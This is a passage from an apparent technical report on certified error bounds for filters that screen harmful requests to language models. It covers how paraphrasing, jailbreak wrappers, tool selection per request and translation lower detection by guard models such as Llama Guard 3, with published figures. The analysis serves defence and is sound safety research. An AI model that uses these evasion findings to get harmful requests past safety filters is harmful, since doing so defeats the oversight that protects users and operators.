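Taking the maximum over every possible combination of feature values avoids the correction, but it removes the benefit of combining features. Suppose ten detectors each supply a feature like the flag, and each agrees with the label 97% of the time. U then contains a distribution under which all ten are wrong on the same 3% of requests, so the bound is no lower than with one detector. Extra detectors can lower the bound only if the builder rules out some combinations of their outputs, for example by showing that no text fools all ten.

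### Bounds on larger datasets

*Efficient Large-Scale Learning of Minimax Risk Classifiers* reports bounds for problems closer to request filtering. Of its seven two-label datasets, three are text, two are images with features from ResNet18 (a standard image network), and two are tables of numbers with 400 random Fourier features added.

| Dataset | Type | Measurements per example | Bound | Error |
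|---|---|---|---|---|
| pulsar | table | 8 + 400 | 6% | 4% |
| house16 | table | 16 + 400 | 27% | 26% |
| cats vs dogs | images | 512 | 21% | 1% |
| yearbook | images | 512 | 31% | 11% |
| rcv1 | text | 47,236 | 19% | 4% |
| real_sim | text | 20,958 | 20% | 13% |
| news20 | text | 1,355,191 | 17% | 4% |

The cats vs dogs row may be the most relevant to a filter, because its features come from a neural network and its error is low. The classifier was wrong on 1% of the images, but the bound was 21%. The 21% bound applies to the randomized rule, while the 1% error is for the deterministic rule. Doubling the bound to cover the deterministic rule would give 42%.

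These experiments set λ to 0.01 standard deviations of each feature, which is 1.2 to 2.4 standard errors for datasets of this size. The earlier experiments used only 0.3 standard errors. To cover all the features at once, λ would need to be at least four standard errors, so certified bounds would be even higher.

The training algorithm can also make the bound slightly too low, because in these experiments it left out constraints that the solution violated by less than 0.01. The paper's Theorem 2 shows that the reported bound can be up to one percentage point below the true minimum as a result. A builder could add one percentage point to the reported bound or run the algorithm for longer. Training took 29 seconds on cats vs dogs, more than two hours on rcv1 and about 39 hours on news20.

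### Boosting and cross-entropy

Mazuelas and Álvarez apply the minimax approach to boosting, which combines many simple rules, such as small decision trees. They tested it on eight datasets with 540 to 1,055 examples each, with λ set to 1/√n. The bound was usually close to the error, but it was too low on three datasets: 20% against an error of 22% on Titanic, 26% against 27% on German, and 25% against 26% on Diabetes. On the other five it was two to four points too high. When they flipped 10% of the training labels at random, the bound was above the error on all eight datasets, because the wrong labels raised the bound more than the error.

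Their Theorem 4 gives a valid bound on the 0-1 error by adding allowances for sampling error, wrong labels and the training examples' incomplete coverage of possible inputs. For small datasets, these allowances make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose the simple rules for Diabetes are decision trees with one split each, and their weights add to 1/2. With 691 training examples and correct labels, the allowance is about 40 percentage points, which raises the 25% to 65%. With a million examples, the allowance would be 1.6 points.

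Bondugula and colleagues use minimax generalized cross-entropy to train whole neural networks. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, their method classified 91.0% of test images correctly, compared with 90.8% for ordinary cross-entropy. With 40% label noise, the figures were 83.5% and 77.3%, respectively.

The bound on the 0-1 error doesn't extend to reworded requests, and it can be very loose. The loss depends on a parameter β, and for a given prediction it can exceed the 0-1 error by up to β − 1, or 40 percentage points at the default β of 1.4. The experiments set λ, which controls the size of the uncertainty set, to 0.00001 standard deviations (about one five-hundredth of a standard error for CIFAR-10), so they provide no reason to think that the set contained the true distribution.

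All three newer methods have a valid 0-1 bound in theory. For the first two, a builder could obtain it by using a larger λ and adding the missing allowances. For the third, the builder would also have to estimate an average over the true distribution of inputs and use features that do not depend on the training requests.

### From overall error to missed requests

Even a tight bound on the 0-1 error may say little about misses. If a share ρ of requests is harmful, misses contribute ρ × miss rate to the error, so

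miss rate ≤ R̄ / ρ.

With a bound of 4.4%, the filter misses at most 8.7% of harmful requests when half of all requests are harmful, and at most 44% when a tenth are. When 4.4% or less of all requests are harmful, the bound doesn't limit how many of them the filter misses.

Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026) point out in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* that the problem arises wherever one class is rare. To limit misses to 10% in traffic that is 1% harmful, the builder would need an R̄ of 0.1%. With the flag as the only feature, and even if it made no mistakes in the sample, the Hoeffding formula would require about 1.8 million labelled requests, and the formula based on sample variances would require about 10,000.

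### Labelling more harmful requests

The simplest remedy is class-balanced training, in which the builder labels as many harmful requests as benign ones, whatever the mix in live traffic. R̄ then bounds the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the miss rate is at most 2R̄. The flag example is already balanced, so its 4.4% bound limits the miss rate to 8.7%. This limit holds even if only 1% of live traffic is harmful, as long as those requests come from the same source as the labelled harmful ones.

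Making the sample 90% harmful would change the limit on misses to R̄/0.9. If R̄ stayed the same, that limit would tighten to 4.8% and the limit on false alarms would loosen to 44%. Training would also push the filter to block more requests, because blocking everything would be wrong on only 10% of the sample.

Changing the mix of harmful and harmless requests has the same effect as weighting the two mistakes differently. Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. The expected loss is then proportional to the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so the best rule is the same as for a balanced sample with equal weights. Operators who know roughly how much worse a miss is can choose the mix accordingly.

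A builder could also keep the natural mix and give each harmful request more weight in the averages, which takes less work but makes the averages less certain. Balancing a sample with 1% harmful requests means giving each one a weight of 50. This raises the largest value of a feature, C in the formula for λ, from 1 to 50, and λ from 0.027 to 1.36. Reweighting also can't replace the missing examples, since 10,000 requests from such traffic include only about 100 harmful ones.

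### Bounding misses directly

Dividing R̄ by ρ assumes that every error might be a miss. A builder can avoid this by defining an uncertainty set for harmful requests alone. Let Ψ(x) be the measurements of a text, τ₁ their averages over the labelled harmful requests, and λ₁ the allowed error. For a fixed filter, the argument behind Theorem 5 gives

miss rate ≤ τ₁ᵀμ + max over x of { miss(x) − Ψ(x)ᵀμ } + λ₁ᵀ|μ|

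for any μ, where miss(x) is the probability that the filter passes text x. The builder chooses the μ that makes the right-hand side smallest.

For the rule that follows the flag, let Ψ be +1 for a flagged text and −1 for an unflagged one. The 5,000 harmful requests give τ₁ = 0.94 and λ₁ = 0.038. The minimum is at μ = −1/2, where the limit on the miss rate is (1 − 0.94 + 0.038)/2, or 4.9%. This limit is well below 8.7%, even though it uses only half the data. With 100 harmful requests and the same 97% agreement, the limit would be 17%.

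For harmful requests from the same source as the sample, counting the misses gives a tighter limit on the miss rate. The flag missed 150 of the 5,000 harmful requests, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of about 3.4% at 95% confidence. The minimax bound is 1.5 points higher, partly because it covers every distribution in the uncertainty set, including distributions of texts that never appeared in the sample. This wider coverage is useful only if it includes other distributions the operator cares about, such as those of reworded attacks.

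Training can't aim only to limit misses, because a filter that blocks everything never misses a harmful request. The standard solution is Neyman–Pearson classification, which caps one error rate and minimizes the other. In a minimax version, the builder would define a second uncertainty set for benign requests, then minimize the worst-case false-alarm rate while capping the worst-case miss rate. The problem would remain convex, because each worst-case rate is a maximum of functions that are linear in the rule. This would give a separate limit for each kind of mistake, which R̄ does not.

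### Letting the filter abstain

Sometimes no filter can meet both limits, because some harmful and benign requests look too much alike. Kalan and colleagues therefore let the classifier abstain. It learns one region for texts that could be harmful and another for texts that could be benign, and it abstains where they overlap. Training minimizes how often texts fall in the overlap, while keeping the share of each class that falls outside its own region below a set limit.

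Each error rate provably stays within its limit plus a slack, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of labelled examples from that class. The slack on missed harmful requests therefore depends on how many harmful requests the builder has labelled, not how many benign ones. A randomized version removes the slack by occasionally treating every text as a possible member of a class, so it abstains slightly more often. Both results contain an unspecified constant, so a builder can't use them to calculate a numerical limit for a particular filter. Applying the Clopper–Pearson limit to fresh requests would provide one.

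With both error limits set at 5%, abstention rates varied widely between datasets. On recordings of brain activity from one person, the best versions abstained on less than 1% of cases. On simulated telescope data with 19,020 events, the best version abstained on 43%, with error rates of 4.2% and 4.9%, while an older method abstained on 60%. In several of the other tests, one error rate slightly exceeded 5%.

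When a harmful-request filter abstained, it would send the request to a slower check, such as a larger classifier or a human reviewer. Anthropic's two-stage system has a similar structure. The bound would then limit only the first stage's misses, and any harmful requests that the second stage passed would add to the total. If the first stage abstained on 43% of requests, most of the filter's safety could depend on the second stage, which the bound does not cover.

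## What happens to the bound when harmful requests are rephrased?

The bound R̄ is guaranteed to hold under a rewording attack only if the attack distribution q is in the uncertainty set U. The usual choice of λ gives no reason to expect this, because it allows only for sampling error, and rewording changes the true averages.

Suppose attackers reword every harmful request in the flag example, and the upstream detector then flags only 60% of them instead of 97%. Benign requests stay the same. In balanced traffic, the flag and the label now agree 78.5% of the time, far below the 95.6% to 98.4% that U allows. The filter blocks whatever the detector flags, so it misses 40% of harmful requests and blocks 3% of benign ones, for an error of 21.5%. The bound is still 4.4% because it depends only on the features, τ and λ, which the builder fixed before the attack.

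A much weaker attack would also move q outside U, since detection of harmful requests only has to fall below 94.3%. A larger sample reduces this tolerance. With 1,000,000 labelled requests, λ would be 0.0027 and the bound 3.1%, and q would leave U once detection fell below 96.7%. The error under the original attack would still be 21.5%, so the filter would be no safer despite the smaller bound.

Purely statistical certificates, such as the one from Jawad and colleagues, have the same gap. The minimax approach at least gives a formula for how much a given shift can raise the error.

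### How far the error can rise

The formula comes from Theorem 7 of *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss*, which bounds the error when λ is too small. The paper states the theorem for the distribution the labelled requests were drawn from, but the argument works for any distribution q.

Training produces weights μ* and a rule that satisfies

h(y|x) ≥ Φ(x, y)ᵀμ* − φ(μ*)

for every text x and label y. Averaging both sides over q gives

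error under q ≤ 1 − E_q[Φ]ᵀμ* + φ(μ*).

The bound from training is R̄ = 1 − τᵀμ* + φ(μ*) + λᵀ|μ*|. Using it to replace φ(μ*) gives

error under q ≤ R̄ + (τ − E_q[Φ])ᵀμ* − λᵀ|μ*|.

A builder who knows how far each average could move, but not in which direction, can use absolute values:

error under q ≤ R̄ + (|E_q[Φ] − τ| − λ)ᵀ|μ*|.

The error can exceed R̄ by at most a sum over all the features. Each feature's term is calculated by subtracting the allowance λ from the distance that rewording moves the feature's average, then multiplying the result by the size of the feature's weight. Rewording can therefore increase the error a lot by slightly moving a heavily weighted feature, but moving a feature whose weight is zero has no effect.

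In the flag example, the attack lowers the average of the only feature from 0.94 to 0.57, a shift of 0.37. Subtracting λ leaves 0.343, and multiplying by the weight of 1/2 gives 17.1 percentage points. Adding this to the 4.4% bound gives 21.5%, which is exactly the true error. They match because the rule's inequality holds with equality for both labels and the whole shift is in the damaging direction. With more features, the formula will usually overestimate the true error.

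Leaving out the absolute values matters when rewording makes requests easier to detect. If the detector flagged every reworded request, the average would rise to 0.97 and the true error would fall to 1.5%. The formula without absolute values gives 1.5%, while the one with them gives 4.5%.

Small shifts can add up when there are many features. In the usual construction, each feature belongs to one label, so rewording harmful requests moves only the features for the harmful label. Suppose the absolute weights on those features add up to 5. If rewording moves each feature's average by 0.02 more than λ allows, the error bound rises by 10 percentage points. A filter built on thousands of activations could have a low error bound on ordinary traffic that becomes useless after a barely noticeable shift in each activation.

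To use the formula, the builder needs E_q[Φ]. For a known paraphrasing program, the builder can easily estimate it by running the program on the labelled harmful requests, checking that the results are still harmful, and averaging their features. The estimate applies to that program and is of little use for an attacker who words things differently. Widening U in advance to cover the expected shift would change both the rule and R̄.

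### An attack inside U can still cause many misses

An attack can also do serious harm while staying inside U. Suppose that only 1% of the labelled requests and of live traffic are harmful, and that the flag again agrees with the label 97% of the time in each class. If detection of harmful requests falls to 60%, the feature's average falls by only 0.0074, well within the λ of 0.027, so the attack distribution is in U. The filter now misses 40% of harmful requests instead of 3%, but the overall error rises only from 3.0% to about 3.4%, and the bound of 4.4% still holds.

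This dilution disappears if the builder bounds misses directly, using averages over harmful requests alone. The same argument applies to that bound. If B is the limit on the miss rate from training and q₁ is the distribution of reworded harmful requests, then

miss rate under q₁ ≤ B + (|E_q₁[Ψ] − τ₁| − λ₁)ᵀ|μ|.

For the flag, B is 4.9%. The average over harmful requests falls from 0.94 to 0.20, which adds (0.74 − 0.038)/2, or 35.1 percentage points. This brings the limit to 40%, which again equals the true miss rate. An operator worried about rewording should monitor this version, because the shift is visible whatever share of the traffic is harmful.

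### Reworded texts outside the sampled range

The shift formulas assume that the rule satisfies its inequality for every possible text. If the builder computed φ over the training texts alone, the rule may violate the inequality on reworded texts. The correction in Theorem 9 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that new requests come from the same source as the training texts.

A small change to the flag example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the detector gives each request a score from −1 (surely benign) to 1 (surely harmful). The feature multiplies this score by the label, with harmful as +1 and benign as −1. Every request in the sample happens to score either 0.5 or −0.5, and the sign is right 97% of the time in each class. Then τ is 0.47 and λ is again 0.027. With φ computed over the sampled texts, the best weight is 1 and the bound is

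1/2 − 0.47 + 0.027 = 5.7%.

The resulting rule blocks requests with positive scores and passes those with negative scores.

Suppose an automated paraphraser rewords the harmful requests. The detector rates about 65% of the results as more blatant and scores them 1, a value absent from the sample. The other 35% score −0.5. The average score of harmful requests is still 0.47, so the attack distribution is at the exact centre of U, and the shift formula adds nothing to the 5.7% bound. But the filter now misses 35% of harmful requests and blocks 3% of benign ones, an error of 19.2%.

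The very high scores cancel out the misses in the average. For a harmful request with a score of 1, the rule's inequality holds only if the rule chooses "harmful" with probability at least 1.5, which is impossible. The shortfall is 0.5 on each such request, and these requests make up about 32% of balanced traffic. Together, the shortfalls add 16.2 percentage points to the 3% error in the sample.

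Taking the maximum over every score the detector can produce restores the guarantee, at a high price. The best weight drops from 1 to 1/2, and the bound becomes

1/2 − 0.47/2 + 0.027/2 = 27.9%.

The rule also becomes less decisive, blocking a request that scores 0.5 with a probability of only 75%. Under the attack, the new rule's error is 26.5%, so the bound holds. The filter is also much worse on ordinary traffic because it must allow for scores that ordinary requests never get.

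As with the ten detectors earlier, adding features lowers such a bound only if the builder can prove that some combinations of values never occur. Some embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers, always output a vector of length 1, and no rewording can change that. If each feature multiplies the label by one of these numbers, the bound before any allowance for sampling error is (1 − ‖τ‖)/2, where ‖τ‖ is the length of the vector of averages. If an embedding has 768 numbers and ‖τ‖ is 0.4, spread evenly, the bound is 30%. If the builder could prove only that each number lies between −1 and 1, the bound would be 49%, barely better than a coin toss. A bound of 30% is much lower but still too high for a filter.

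### Measured drops on harmful requests

The invented fall in detection from 97% to 60% is similar to one in published tests. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* tests detectors that screen requests to image generators. The strength setting of its paraphrasing attack determines how much of each prompt the attack paraphrases. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each detector caught on ViSU, a dataset that pairs each harmful prompt with a similar benign one. HyPE, the paper's own detector, flags prompts whose embeddings lie unusually far from those of benign prompts.

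| Detector | Original prompts | Strength 0.4 | Strength 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPE | 98% | 67% | 58% |
| NSFW-Classifier | 80% | 65% | 57% |
| Latent Guard | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| DiffGuard | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Detoxify | 26% | 0% | 0% |

In all of these tests, 97% to 98% of the prompts that HyPE flagged were harmful. If the attacked test had equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, like the original dataset, HyPE's false-alarm rate stayed near 2% while its 0-1 error rose from 2% to about 18% and then 22%. A certificate based on the original prompts could have been correct for ordinary traffic but too low by a factor of ten under attack.

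The size of the drop also depends on the requests. On NSFW56K, a dataset of sexual prompts, NSFW-Classifier caught 95% of the originals, but the lower-strength attack got past it 82% of the time. On ViSU, the same detector still caught 65% of the requests rephrased at that strength. So a shift measured on one set of requests can be a poor estimate of the shift on another, even with the same detector and paraphraser.

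That attack used each detector's outputs to steer the paraphrases. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) tested rewordings that nobody had tuned against the filters. Their set has 2,248 requests, each with the same label as its original. Of the harmful ones, 662 have surface changes such as slang, dialect, technical terms or misspellings, 750 add an argument that makes the request sound legitimate, and 300 use common jailbreak wrappers. The other 536 requests are benign but look harmful because they use the same wrappers or contain alarming words.

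The table gives each filter's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful request above a random benign one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the percentage of reworded harmful requests that each filter caught when it flagged the same percentage of benign requests as the language model behind it refused, typically 4.5%. The figures in the last two columns are medians over 15 language models.

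| Filter | AUROC, ordinary requests | AUROC, reworded set | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.000 | 0.811 | 40% |
| Neural network on sentence embeddings | 0.98–0.99 | 0.811 | 35% |
| Linear classifier on model activations | at least 0.998 | 0.809 | 32% |
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | 0.96–0.98 | 0.75 | 24% |

Someone building a minimax risk classifier would probably use features like those in the last three rows. All of these separated ordinary harmful requests from benign ones almost perfectly, so with enough data they might have given a low bound. But on the reworded set, even Llama Guard 3 missed 60% of harmful requests at the 4.5% false-alarm rate, a 0-1 error of about 32% when harmful and benign requests are equally common.

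These results probably exaggerate the effect of rewording alone. The benign requests in the set are designed to look harmful, so a filter needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms and catches fewer harmful requests. Many of the harmful requests also contain new material, such as a justification, and may not count as rewordings in the strict sense of S(x).

Surface changes seem to matter less than added arguments. Mishra and colleagues measured the two effects separately for a monitor that reads a model's activations. Surface changes lowered its AUROC by 0.08 with 100 training examples per class, but by only 0.02 with 2,000. Persuasive framing still lowered it by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model. A linear classifier on the same kind of activations overcame the framing when it had 2,000 examples per class, so the vulnerability isn't inherent in the activations.

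Rewording can also make an attack less effective. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that first compares each prompt with a database of known jailbreaks and then has an AI agent examine it. GPT-4o-mini replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt no longer resembled anything in the database. The agent missed 3.3% of the reworded prompts, compared with 6.9% of the originals. The paper suggests that the substitutions may have damaged whatever made the jailbreaks work.

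This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. The attack was meant only to evade the database and did not use the agent's decisions. Only 232 of the prompts (16%) evaded the database, and the agent let through 48 of those (21%). An attacker who sent only the prompts that had evaded the database would succeed three times as often as with the originals.

### Paraphrased responses and consistency training

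*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) is the most detailed study of paraphrasing and guard models, but it tests responses, so its figures don't measure how often a harmful-request filter would miss reworded requests. It covers two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian and Google's ShieldGemma. These models can also screen requests, but here they scored the safety of a language model's answers from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the answers, paraphrased them and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning.

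The researchers counted an answer as flipped when at least one paraphrase of it got a different label from the original. Fewer than 1% of the answers that a guard model had confidently labelled safe (a score of at least 0.75) flipped, compared with between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently labelled unsafe (a score of 0.25 or less). An attacker wants the second kind of flip, from unsafe to safe. The unsafe group may have been small, though, since several of its flip rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

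Some flips may also have been correct. On a benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen accepted as equivalent met the chosen standard. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but then it recognized just 7% of the true paraphrases. One of the paper's examples pairs "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard 3 scored the first 0.21 and the second 0.90. The second sentence lets authorized people in, so the two don't mean the same thing. The shift inequality measures damage from rewording only if the true label stays the same.

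For a cleaner test, Pinneri and Louizos used sets of refusals and agreements that people had written and checked. The larger Llama Guard 3's average score for each version of the refusal was between 0.96 and 1.00. But for 16 of the 19 alternative wordings, the score on at least one prompt was more than 0.25 below the original refusal's, and the largest drop was 0.99. If people chose among these wordings at random, the average of a feature based on the score would barely change, but an attacker who could search for the worst wording could move it across almost its full range, so repeated attempts need separate treatment.

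Consistency training tries to reduce this sensitivity by fine-tuning each guard model to give all paraphrases of an answer nearly the same score. Flip rates, averaged over the three confidence groups, fell from 28–51% to 7–25%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a standard safety test, rose by one to three percentage points for five of the six models and barely changed for the sixth. If a minimax risk classifier used such a score as a feature, rewording would move the feature's average less and, by the shift inequality, could do less damage. But the training doesn't guarantee a limit on the shift, so it can't supply the missing part of a proof.

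A filter can also score paraphrases consistently and still be wrong, for example by passing everything. Training the models towards the plain average of the paraphrases' scores often made them flip even less, but they rated more answers safe and became less accurate. The method that improved accuracy used a more cautious target, which depends on how the scores are spread and usually lies below the middle.

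The improvement carried over only partly to styles not used in training, such as legalese and pirate talk. All six models flipped their labels less often on answers they had confidently labelled unsafe, and the range of flip rates fell from 20–85% to 17–37%. But three of the six flipped more often than before on answers they had confidently labelled safe.

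## Can the uncertainty set be drawn around rephrasings?

R̄ holds under attack only if U contains every distribution that a rewording attacker could produce. The usual sets allow only for sampling error, but *Minimax risk classifiers with 0-1 loss* notes that most of its results also hold when τ comes from other kinds of estimate. It mentions differences between the training and test distributions as a reason to use such estimates.

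The attacker considered here replaces each harmful request x with any text in S(x), keeps the label, and leaves benign requests alone. S(x) includes x itself. If A(x′|x) is the probability that the attacker sends x′ in place of x, the attack distribution is

q(x′, harmful) = Σ p\*(x, harmful) A(x′|x) and q(x, benign) = p\*(x, benign),

where p\* is the distribution before the attack and the sum runs over all requests x. The attacker may know the filter, choose at random and treat every request differently, but may not use texts outside S(x) or change which underlying requests people make. Let Q be the set of all distributions this attacker can produce.

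A builder could try to cover Q in four ways: with known rewording tools, with existing methods for changing data, with the full range of each feature over S(x), or with features that rewording barely changes. The components of these constructions come from published work, but the containment proof and the flag calculations below do not. Nobody appears to have tested the constructions on a harmful-request filter.

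### Mixing known rewording tools

The builder could collect K programs that reword text and run each one on the labelled harmful requests. Program k gives an attack distribution q_k. An attacker who uses program k for a share w_k of requests produces the mixture Σ w_k q_k. A rule's error is an average over the distribution, so

error under Σ w_k q_k = Σ w_k × (error under q_k).

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so no mixture of tools is worse than the worst single tool. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) makes the same point about group distributionally robust optimization, which trains models to do well on the worst of several known groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) states that, under suitable convexity conditions, the model with the smallest worst-group loss also minimizes the average loss for some weighting of the groups.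 Training against several tools may then only require finding the right mix of training data.

Feature averages combine in the same way. In the flag example, three tools might cut detection of harmful requests from 97% to 90%, 80% and 60%, which would lower the feature's average from 0.94 to 0.87, 0.77 and 0.57. If U runs from 0.57 to 0.94, with an allowance for sampling error at each end, it contains all these distributions and their mixtures. The bound is then about 23%, while the error under the worst tool is 21.5%.

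*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) argues for building uncertainty sets from mixtures of known processes, because sets defined by distance from the sample can have worst cases that are meaningless noise. Mixtures of rephrasing tools avoid this problem because they contain only texts that some tool wrote.

However, mixtures don't cover an attacker who picks the best tool for each request. If two tools each get 20% of harmful requests past the flag, but never the same ones, every mixture also gets 20% past. An attacker who tries both tools on each request and keeps whichever works gets 40% past.

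The set also doesn't cover tools the builder didn't collect. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe by rewriting only the user's instruction and keeping the agent's actions and the correct labels the same. Six kinds of English rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a change in spacing did. Translation often had a larger effect. One small general-purpose model changed 11% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Amharic, and a purpose-built guard changed 12% in Swahili. When one instruction was translated into Turkish, another guard went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to blocking 92%.

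A builder who had collected only English rewording tools could therefore have drawn U much too small. These figures are not miss rates, since the guards judged actions and many of the changed verdicts were stricter. Translation also barely changed the strongest models' verdicts.

### Methods for shift and drift

Several minimax risk classifiers already deal with distributions that change, but each relies on information or assumptions that an attacker can undermine.

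*Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) assumes that the mix of texts changes while each text keeps the same probability of being harmful. It also assumes that the builder knows how much more common each text has become, or has unlabelled texts from the new distribution. The method gives each training example a weight β and each new request a weight α. With one choice of weights and a cap of 10, a text that has become 100 times as common gets β = 10 and α = 0.1, so it counts ten times in the averages but gets a less confident prediction.

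A text that could not have occurred in training gets α = 0, and the randomized rule labels it by coin toss. This could happen to many new rewordings. The uncertainty set also fixes the distribution of texts to the new one, so it can contain q only if the builder already knows which texts q produces. Last week's traffic samples last week's attack, but attackers can change their wording afterwards.

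Attackers can also break the assumption about labels when the text alone doesn't show whether a request is harmful. Suppose 90 benign users and 10 attackers send the same ambiguous text. If another 80 attackers switch to it, the probability that a request with that text is harmful rises from 10% to 50%. The definition of S(x) rules out such cases by requiring a fixed label, but real traffic may contain them.

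Concept drift is a more general kind of change, in which the relationship between texts and labels can also shift. Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2022), in *Minimax Classification under Concept Drift with Multidimensional Adaptation and Performance Guarantees*, update the estimate of each feature's average whenever a newly labelled example arrives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes over T requests is at most the sum of three terms:

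- the error bounds R̄ at each step, added together
- a penalty for each step at which λ was smaller than the actual error in τ
- √(2T ln(1/δ)).

For 10,000 requests and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 245 mistakes, or 2.4 percentage points. The penalty is harder to determine because it depends on the true averages, which the builder doesn't know. When the attack on the flag begins, the penalty is 17.1 percentage points per request, the same as in the shift inequality. It stays high until the estimate catches up.

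To adapt, the method needs the true label of each request after the filter decides. A benign user whose request is blocked may complain, but someone who gets a harmful request through has no reason to report it. An operator would have to label a sample of the passed requests to notice the attack.

Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano (2025), in *Supervised Learning with Evolving Tasks and Performance Guarantees*, extend this approach to sequences of related tasks, which for a filter could be successive months of traffic. They assume that the distribution follows a random walk, so that each change is independent of the others and zero on average. After each month, the estimate of a feature's average moves part of the way towards the new sample average:

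new estimate = old estimate + η × (sample average − old estimate),

η = (s_old + d) / (s_new + s_old + d).

Here s_old and s_new are the expected squared errors of the old estimate and the new sample average, and d is the expected squared change from one month to the next. If the builder knows these quantities and the random-walk assumption is correct, no other unbiased linear estimate has a smaller expected squared error.

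Suppose the flag's average normally moves by 0.01 a month and an attack suddenly lowers it by 0.37. A set based on normal changes would not contain the new distribution. Once the builder has labelled 100 requests from the attack, the estimate adapts quickly. If d is the average of the last two squared changes, including the sudden one, η is about 0.91 and the estimate falls from 0.94 to 0.60, close to the true 0.57. But by then the attackers may be using another wording.

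The paper supports its random-walk assumption with data on flight delays and on photographs of faces sorted by age. Nobody chose the changes in those data to defeat a classifier, whereas an attacker can push the averages in the same direction every month, or do nothing for six months and then make one large change.

### Using the full range of each feature

To cover every attacker in Q, the builder can start from S(x) instead of from examples of attacks. For each labelled request x and each feature j, let

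ℓⱼ(x, y) = the lowest value of Φⱼ(x′, y) over all x′ in S(x),

uⱼ(x, y) = the highest value of Φⱼ(x′, y) over all x′ in S(x).

For benign requests, which the attacker leaves alone, both equal Φⱼ(x, y). Averaging these values over the labelled requests gives two vectors, τ_low and τ_high, and the uncertainty set is

U_S = { p : τ_low − λ ≤ E_p[Φ] ≤ τ_high + λ }.

This is still a standard uncertainty set for a minimax risk classifier. Its mean vector is the midpoint (τ_low + τ_high)/2, and its confidence vector is (τ_high − τ_low)/2 + λ, so the training problem has the same form as before.

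The proof that U_S contains all of Q is short. Draw a request and label (X, Y) from p\*, and let X′ be the text that arrives after the attack. If the request is harmful, X′ is in S(X). If it is benign, X′ = X. In both cases

ℓⱼ(X, Y) ≤ Φⱼ(X′, Y) ≤ uⱼ(X, Y)

for every feature j. Taking averages gives

E[ℓⱼ] ≤ E_q[Φⱼ] ≤ E[uⱼ].

τ_low and τ_high estimate the two outer averages, which depend on p\* and S but not on the attacker's choices. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, every E[ℓⱼ] is at least its estimate minus λ and every E[uⱼ] is at most its estimate plus λ. When all these bounds hold, U_S contains every q in Q.

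The formula for λ is still C√(2 ln(2m/δ)/n). There are now twice as many averages to estimate, but each needs only a one-sided bound, so the number of possible failures is the same.

The guarantee depends on the same sampling event for every attacker, so it still holds if the attacker chooses rewordings after seeing the filter and even the training data. The builder still has to choose the features before seeing the labelled requests, and the maximum in φ has to include the reworded texts.

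In the flag example, suppose that 25% of harmful requests have at least one version in S(x) that escapes the flag, including the 3% that already escape it. The lowest value of the feature is −1 for these requests and +1 for the other 75%, so its average over harmful requests is 0.50. The average over benign requests remains 0.94. In balanced traffic, the lower mean is therefore (0.50 + 0.94)/2 = 0.72, and the bound is

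R̄ = (1 − 0.72 + 0.027)/2 ≈ 15.4%.

An attacker who always found a version that escapes the filter would make it miss 25% of harmful requests. If the filter also flagged 3% of benign requests, the error would be 14%. The other 1.4 percentage points of the bound are the usual allowance for sampling error. This bound holds for every attacker in Q, unlike the original bound of 4.4%.

For harmful requests alone, the lower mean is 0.50 and λ₁ is 0.038, so the limit on misses is (1 − 0.50 + 0.038)/2, or 26.9%. This is tighter than the 30.8% limit from doubling 15.4%.

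Finding the lowest and highest values can take a lot of computation. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word of a film review with a similar word. A typical review had about 10³¹ possible versions, too many to check, but some features make checking them all unnecessary. If a feature averages a number attached to each word, we can find its lowest value by choosing the lowest number for each word separately. With nine choices per word, a 200-word text needs only 1,800 lookups.

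For neural networks, Jia and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which starts from the lowest and highest possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each later value. The interval may be wider than the true range, but the containment proof still works because it requires only lower and upper limits. Networks trained to keep these intervals narrow classified 75% of film reviews correctly under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary training and 35% for training on randomly reworded examples. But the intervals get much looser as networks grow. A year later, Jones, Jia and colleagues called such bounds vacuous for BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards.

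### Distributions that no attacker can produce

With one feature, U_S closely matches what the attacker can do. With several features, each may reach its lowest value under a different rewording, but U_S allows them all to take their lowest values at once.

Suppose two detectors, A and B, never flag benign requests. Both flag every version of 75% of harmful requests. Each of the remaining 25% has one rewording that A misses and another that B misses, but none that both miss. Then a filter that blocks a request if either detector flags it makes no mistakes under any attack.

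The minimax bound doesn't reflect this. The lower mean of each detector's feature is 0.75, so U_S includes a distribution in which both detectors are wrong on the same 12.5% of requests. R̄ is 12.5% even with unlimited data.

Jia and colleagues face the same problem with word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network. They draw a box around the vectors of all permitted replacements, but the box can include vectors that don't represent any word. They reduce this unused space by training the word vectors so that the replacements fill more of their box.

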